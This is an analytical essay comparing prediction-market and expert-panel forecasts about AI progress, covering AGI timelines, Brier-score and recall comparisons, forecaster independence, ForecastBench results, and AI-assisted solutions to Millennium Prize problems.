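We can use Metaculus to check the remainder, because its AGI questions don't depend on an announcement and its users don't have money tied up. In mid-2026, its median forecast for the harder question was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. (The July and October copies of the page have identical figures, so the October copy was probably out of date.) The forecast therefore put the chance at about 75% by late 2036, while LEAP's experts would have put it below 20%.

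Part of this gap must also come from the different definitions. Only Metaculus includes a robotics test, but LEAP requires high performance in every desk job at a limited cost, and most of the panel must have had time to notice and agree. A system could pass the Metaculus tests in a laboratory years before it met all of LEAP's conditions.

The other explanation is that different people answered. Around 1,900 users have forecast on the Metaculus question, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to be among them. But LEAP's experts and superforecasters are also very different groups, and their medians on the same question were only three years apart. This suggests that the question matters more than the group. To test this, someone would have to ask the same people both questions.

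### Whether forecasts have moved closer

One LEAP result meets all four conditions, although it compares experts with superforecasters rather than with a market. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, to forecast AI's impact by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

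The figures below cover only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so changes in who took part can't explain the movement.

| Group | Average, summer 2025 | Average, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Over the nine months, the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points, so the two groups converged by the definition above. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 points.

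An average rise of 0.20 is modest, equivalent to a panelist moving a fifth of her probability up one level, for instance from credit cards to electricity. Individual changes were often much larger, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than a full point and 11% lowering it by as much. With so much variation, chance could account for some of the convergence.

Superforecasters also now expect faster AI progress than experts do on some questions. In LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that when the two groups disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. In the eighth wave, superforecasters gave the earlier date for AGI. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. The questions differed between the waves, so this may not be a general change.

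Nobody can yet run the same test on experts and market prices for AGI, because LEAP has published AGI dates from only one wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the ninth wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarizes the tenth, which ended on July 7 and covered health, wealth and happiness. Neither summary updates the AGI forecast.

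If LEAP repeats the question in spring 2027, its gap with Kalshi could be smaller even if nobody has changed their mind, because less time will remain for OpenAI to make an announcement. If there has been no announcement by then and each forecast assumes the same chance of one every year, Kalshi's 44% should have fallen to about 35%, and LEAP's 6% to about 4%. The gap would then be 31 points instead of 38, which a careless reader could mistake for experts and traders moving closer to agreement.

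### The comparisons side by side

| Sources | When asked | Forecasts | Same event? | Same dates? | Same kind of number? | Two points in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and Manifold; Expert Survey | January 2024; 2023 | 2031–2038; 2047 | No | Nearly | Yes, years | Only roughly |
| Kalshi, OpenAI before 2030; LEAP experts | Early April 2026; April 20 to May 11, 2026 | 44%; about 6% | No | Nearly | After conversion | No |
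| Polymarket, OpenAI before 2027; LEAP experts | April 27, 2026; April 20 to May 11, 2026 | 16%; about 1% | No | Yes | After conversion | No |
| Metaculus, harder question; LEAP experts | Mid-2026; April 20 to May 11, 2026 | 2030; about 2057 | Partly | Nearly | After conversion | No |
| LEAP experts; LEAP superforecasters, on AGI | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | 2050; 2047, both conditional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
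| LEAP experts; LEAP superforecasters, on impact | Summer 2025 and spring 2026 | 7.86 and 7.50, then 8.06 and 7.89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No published study appears to compare a real-money market with an expert panel on matched AI questions. Political scientists have come closer in their own field. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, which monitors the state of American democracy, compares experts, Metaculus users and three AI forecasting systems on the same events. The "AI" in the title refers to the forecasters. The study is carefully designed, but only six of the events have expert forecasts, and the forecast dates differ. One AI system made its forecasts on June 16, while the Metaculus figures are from August 11.

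One question from LEAP's ninth wave would suit a direct comparison between market prices and expert forecasts. It asked when the US, UK or EU would, for safety reasons, restrict a new AI system's first release to the public. Experts and superforecasters both had a median forecast of 50% by 2030, and the experts' medians for the other two dates were 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. An exchange could list contracts with those three deadlines and LEAP's resolution rule, and LEAP could repeat the question a year later. Nobody would need to convert a conditional forecast or guess how a company might use the term "AGI".

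For a fair comparison, the exchange would have to copy LEAP's resolution rule exactly. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count for LEAP, because the question was about restrictions on a model's release and these models were already out. But a contract on whether a government would "block an AI model" could have paid Yes that day. The market price and the panel's forecast would then have seemed to disagree, even though traders and experts had both foreseen the order.

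### Whether agreement would be independent evidence

Suppose a reader gives some AI event a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. A high market price persuades her to double the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. She then learns that an expert panel also thinks the event likely. If the panel reached its view independently and is equally informative, she should double the odds again, to 4 to 4, or 50%. If the panelists simply looked up the price, she should stay at 33%. (All these numbers are invented.)

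Real forecasters fall somewhere between these cases. Market prices and Metaculus forecasts are public, so a LEAP panelist can check them before answering, and traders can read LEAP's reports. Todd, for example, published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, then joined the LEAP panel that August. A trader who read the article and then LEAP's results would be counting some of Todd's opinion twice.

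Forecasters also react to the same news. Traders, researchers and Metaculus users all saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 come out, so it isn't surprising that their predicted dates moved in the same direction. The progress was real and they were right to take it into account, but it was the same evidence for all of them. This weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that a shift across several independent methods strengthens the signal.

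A newer worry is that forecasters consult the same AI models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from different companies. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in perfect step. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

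n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, so consulting all three adds little to consulting one. At a correlation of 0.2, which Spiro considers typical of people in a crowd, three forecasters would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcomes. If two people independently guessed at random between 40% and 60% on the same long series of coin tosses, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, because each would be wrong by roughly 50 points every time, in a direction that depends on the coin. All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

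Spiro then tested whether this bias had affected human forecasters. For 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he compared the community forecast before that month with the first one after February 1, 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly towards what the AI models would have predicted, with a correlation of 0.20. But they had also moved towards the correct answer, and once Spiro accounted for that, he found no significant influence from the models.

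This is weak evidence that human crowds are still independent of AI. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It also used forecasts made about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people would have used it for forecasting. Forecasters also had little reason to copy such models, which were much less accurate than the crowd. The best of the three Spiro tested had a Brier score of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community.

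By 2026 they had good reason to copy AI forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, though de Neufville works with a company that makes one such system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. Some AI systems also trade. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a start-up founder says his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Researchers who study forecasts also use AI models. Sarma and colleagues had three models draft most of their review.

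Market prices also influence AI systems. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that had a Brier score of 0.075 when it could see market prices, compared with 0.096 for the prices alone. An earlier AI system with access to the prices scored 0.109, so it would have done better by repeating them. If an expert asks a chatbot about an AI event and the chatbot finds the Polymarket price, the expert's survey answer may partly reflect that price. A trader who then reads the survey could take it as confirmation of the price.

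Survey organisers could measure some of this dependence by asking panelists for a forecast before and after showing them the market price, and by recording who had used an AI model. If the first answers already matched the market, the agreement would mean much more than if only the second ones did. Analysts could also check which source tends to move first after news.

LEAP's experts could look up Kalshi's 44% price, and traders could read LEAP's earlier reports, which were cautious about AI progress. But copying would have brought Kalshi's price and LEAP's forecast closer together, so it can't explain why they were so far apart in spring 2026.

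## Scoring markets and experts on AI questions that have been settled

Markets and experts could agree about AI and both be wrong, so testing their reliability means checking their forecasts on questions that have since been settled. Published scores should be interpreted carefully because they depend on which questions were included, when the forecasts were recorded and what counted as correct.

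### Accuracy and recall

Polymarket's best-known figure is that its prices are about 90% accurate a month before a contract settles (it reported 90.4% in March 2025). The figure comes from a public dashboard by the data scientist Alex McCullough, according to ForkLog's *Polymarket’s Prediction Accuracy Rated at 94% by Expert*. As Fan and colleagues explain, this measure counts a contract as correct if the price was on the right side of 50 cents. If the event happens, a price of 51 cents earns as much credit as one of 99.

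Of the Yes/No markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026, 74% resolved to No, so a person who answered No every time would have been 74% accurate without reading the questions. Prices with 90.4% accuracy are clearly better, but by much less than "90% accurate" suggests. The comparison is rough because McCullough's sample may not have had the same share of No outcomes. He left out extreme probabilities, according to *Polymarket Is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025).

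Recall is the share of events that happened that were priced at 50 cents or more at a given time beforehand. It can be poor even when accuracy is high. In the example above, 260 of the thousand contracts resolve to Yes, and 96 of the thousand are priced on the wrong side of 50 cents. Recall is 100% if none of those 96 contracts are for events that happened, but only 63% (164 out of 260) if all of them are.

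Polymarket's 25 contracts on a US strike on Iran are a real example. A week before the strike, the seven that later resolved to No all cost less than 50 cents. Of the 18 that resolved to Yes, only eight cost more than 50 cents. Accuracy was therefore 60% (15 of 25), but recall was only 44% (8 of 18).

Recall can also make a forecaster look better than they are, since anyone who always answers Yes gets 100%. The Brier score penalises both wrong Yes and wrong No forecasts. In August 2026, Polymarket reported a Brier score of 0.0627 for its prices. Giving every contract a 26% chance, the base rate, would score 0.26 × 0.74, or 0.192, so the prices did far better. But any such score depends on when the forecasts are made. Polymarket's accuracy rose from 90.1% a month ahead to more than 98% four hours ahead, when many outcomes are practically known. AI contracts are also a small part of the total,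 so none of these figures is good evidence of how accurate AI markets are.

### The 2022 tournament

The longest record for experts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes.

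AI did better than both groups expected. Language models scored well above the forecasts on three benchmarks, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to these outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
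|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, but it is hard to say how much credit they deserve. They gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But a single mistake, underestimating how fast language models would improve, could explain the errors on all four. If the four outcomes count as one observation, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1, the typical ratio for a single outcome.

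The experts' optimism also made their forecasts less accurate on other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, so experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

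Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such rules work well for rare events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions were about.

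Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This is a good reason to trust a panel's median over a single expert quoted in the news, although the median was not demonstrably more accurate than a forecast that extended the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey that the AI Digest had promoted on X and in its newsletter. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, but they were not an expert panel. Half of all respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

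| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
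| Americans who name computers or technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The starting levels for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which some respondents did not have in front of them.)

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, while the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. If so, part of the error was in predicting what companies would announce, a problem that also affects contracts on AGI announcements.

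The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. However, three related decisions by one company are a very small test.

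LEAP's monthly panel has made a forecast for the end of 2026 that already looks too low. The panel was forecasting how long a software task can be, in hours of human expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

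On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year, and a further 10% rise in the nearly eight months left would be enough to pass the experts' median. Panelists who answered early could not have known about the result, but they expected the record to take the rest of 2026 to roughly double.

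### The Millennium Prize Problems

The closest thing to a direct comparison of markets and experts on a major AI event concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one, and only one had been solved before 2026.

LEAP asked its panel for the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help to do so. In *Wave 2* (2025), which collected answers in August and September 2025, the median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely, and a quarter put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more.

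The first solution came within a year. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution by one of its internal systems in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The solution showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also reported.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

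If LEAP's organisers accept either proof under the question's rule, the experts' forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.81 for 2027 and 0.64 for 2030. A single event can't show that the experts were badly calibrated, but this miss is in the same direction as the tournament's.

Some of the low forecasts may have reflected doubts about the timing of the prize more than doubts about the mathematics. Several panelists pointed out that Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. They were right to expect a delay. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reported on December 6 that Clay was withholding the money until mathematicians understood the proof.

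The best match among the markets is Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, where traders use play money. In July 2025, it gave a 31% chance to the years 2025 to 2029. Experts surveyed a month or two later gave a 20% chance by 2030. The market's options covered only the years up to 2050 and their prices added up to about 100%, which left no room for the possibility that AI would take longer. This makes it unclear whether the traders were closer than the experts, as their higher figure suggests.

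The answers for later years give a way to adjust for this. Manifold's prices implied an 82% chance by the end of 2039, while LEAP's experts said 60% by 2040. Scaling Manifold's prices down to match the experts' 60% lowers the figure for 2025 to 2029 from 31% to about 23%, which removes most of the traders' apparent lead.

Metaculus users were also surprised. In November 2025, the forecast on isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) was 38%, and the median date for the next solution on a related question was September 2031. According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the central estimate for when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved was 2035 just days before Alpöge's announcement. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

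Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so an estimate from active users would probably have been somewhat earlier than 2035. The Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July, so forecasters were moving in the right direction, but far too slowly.

Kalshi's real-money contract on the same problems, described in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, pays only if Clay officially announces an award. On June 8, 2026, its prices implied a 3% chance of an award before 2027, 13% before 2028 and 38% before 2030. Two of the problems were solved that year, but an award before 2027 remains very unlikely, so the 3% forecast will probably earn an excellent score.

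The 13% is harder to defend. If Clay keeps to its two-year wait, only a solution published by the end of 2025 could win a prize before 2028. Traders may have expected an exception, or they may have overpaid for an unlikely outcome, as bettors often do. The rule also requires a "positive proof" and excludes a disproof, so traders could dispute whether a proof that the fluid equations can break down qualifies.

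### Scores for AI questions

In about 2023, Metaculus analysed its own record on 64 settled yes/no questions about AI. Its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, averaged over the time each question was open. A second forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records, scored 0.182. On the 568 questions about all subjects that Spiro used to test AI models, the community scored 0.084. The 0.207 and 0.084 scores may come from different points in the time the questions were open, but the gap suggests that AI questions are unusually hard.

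Critics had called the community's record on AI "near chance", since always saying 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus replied with a simulation that assumed its forecasts were perfectly calibrated, and luck alone still produced a score worse than the actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the forecasters' calibration, but it also means their forecasts were often close to 50% and so not very informative. The forecasters did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities, with an average error of 0.096 on a similar scale, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value as equally likely.

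A small set of contracts can at least show how such a score works for markets. The table includes contracts on AI companies from earlier sections that had a dated price at least five days before the deadline and an outcome that later events made clear. It also includes two Manifold contracts on the Riemann hypothesis, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* and *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*.

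| Contract | Price | Date of price | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 released by April 23, 2026 | 64% | April 16, 2026 | Yes | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.5 released by April 30, 2026 | 89% | April 16, 2026 | Yes | 0.012 |
| US users regain Claude Fable 5 by June 22, 2026 | 61% | June 16, 2026 | Almost certainly No | 0.372 |
| OpenAI's Astra released by August 31, 2026 | 13% | August 14, 2026 | No | 0.017 |
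| Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026 | 74% | August 19, 2026 | No | 0.548 |
| AI writes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2025 | 1% | December 15, 2025 | No | 0.000 |
| OpenAI is first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, before 2027 | 3% | April 19, 2026 | No | 0.001 |

The Brier score for the seven contracts is 0.154. Prices were on the right side of 50% for five of them, the same number that always answering No would have got right. Recall was 100%, but only two contracts resolved to Yes, and both depended on the same product launch.

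The score also depends heavily on which contracts are in the set. Without the two on the Riemann hypothesis, it rises to 0.216, slightly worse than Metaculus's 0.207. The 3% price received a nearly perfect score because Anthropic proved the hypothesis before OpenAI did, even if traders had no idea that a proof was only seven months away.

Seven contracts are far too few to judge the markets, and they are not a random sample. News sites covered several of them because their prices had moved or their outcomes were in doubt, so the set probably contains too many surprises. It has no leaderboard contracts, whose outcomes are often easier to predict. Astra's contracts for September are missing because OpenAI first released the model only to selected organisations, and whether that counts as a release depends on the resolution rule.

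### Forecasters who can see the market price

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasters by the Forecasting Research Institute, has far more data, but it covers all subjects and doesn't score AI questions separately. Half of its questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and another forecasting platform. For each of these questions, forecasters see the "market price" from ten days before their answers are due. On platforms without trading, this is a community forecast.

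Few forecasters improve on that price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 entries, almost all from AI systems, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of the 527 entries would beat the market by luck.

The 442 figure slightly overstates the case. ForecastBench compares forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters saw. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one, so some entries did worse than the market only because they lacked the newer information. Dominus found that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

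In an experiment, the Institute's own AI models forecast more accurately when they were given the market price. ForecastBench converts a Brier score B into an index of 100 × (1 − √B), so always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

Two entries came close to beating the market: a system from the company Cassi AI and the median of a group of superforecasters. Each passes the usual statistical test if tested alone. Dominus considers testing them alone fair because others had singled out both before his analysis. On 57 settled questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100.

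In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system had become the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, had already objected to such comparisons. The superforecasters answered only once, in 2024, under time pressure and without working in teams, while AI systems have kept improving and answer different questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and has planned a new round.

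Good Judgment also objects that some models copy the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Copying is a sensible way to get a good score, but it isn't evidence of skill. It also complicates the claim of parity, because an AI system and a superforecaster who both start from the market price should do about equally well.

For the same reason, ForecastBench can't show that markets beat independent experts. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The results do support the rule that when a forecaster already knows the price of a well-traded contract, most attempts to adjust it make the forecast worse. The rule is weaker for uncertain events, since half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and forecasters did best relative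 to the market when the price was near 50%.

### From short-term scores to long-term forecasts

A reliable comparison of markets and experts on AI would need dozens more questions that both had answered. The Millennium Prize Problems provide only one shared event, and the market and expert questions about it don't match exactly. Even with 57 questions on ForecastBench, the estimated lead of superforecasters over the market ranged from 0.002 to 0.035 in Brier score, or from trivial to substantial. The new questions would also have to cover different parts of AI, because one unexpectedly good model can settle many benchmark questions at once.

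Doing better on settled questions would be only weak evidence of better forecasts about AGI. Most of these questions ran for weeks or months. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on them had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Similarly, in the survey for 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on that year's questions as those who expected it later.

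The tournament's next questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, whereas the opposite result would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by only 99 to 91.
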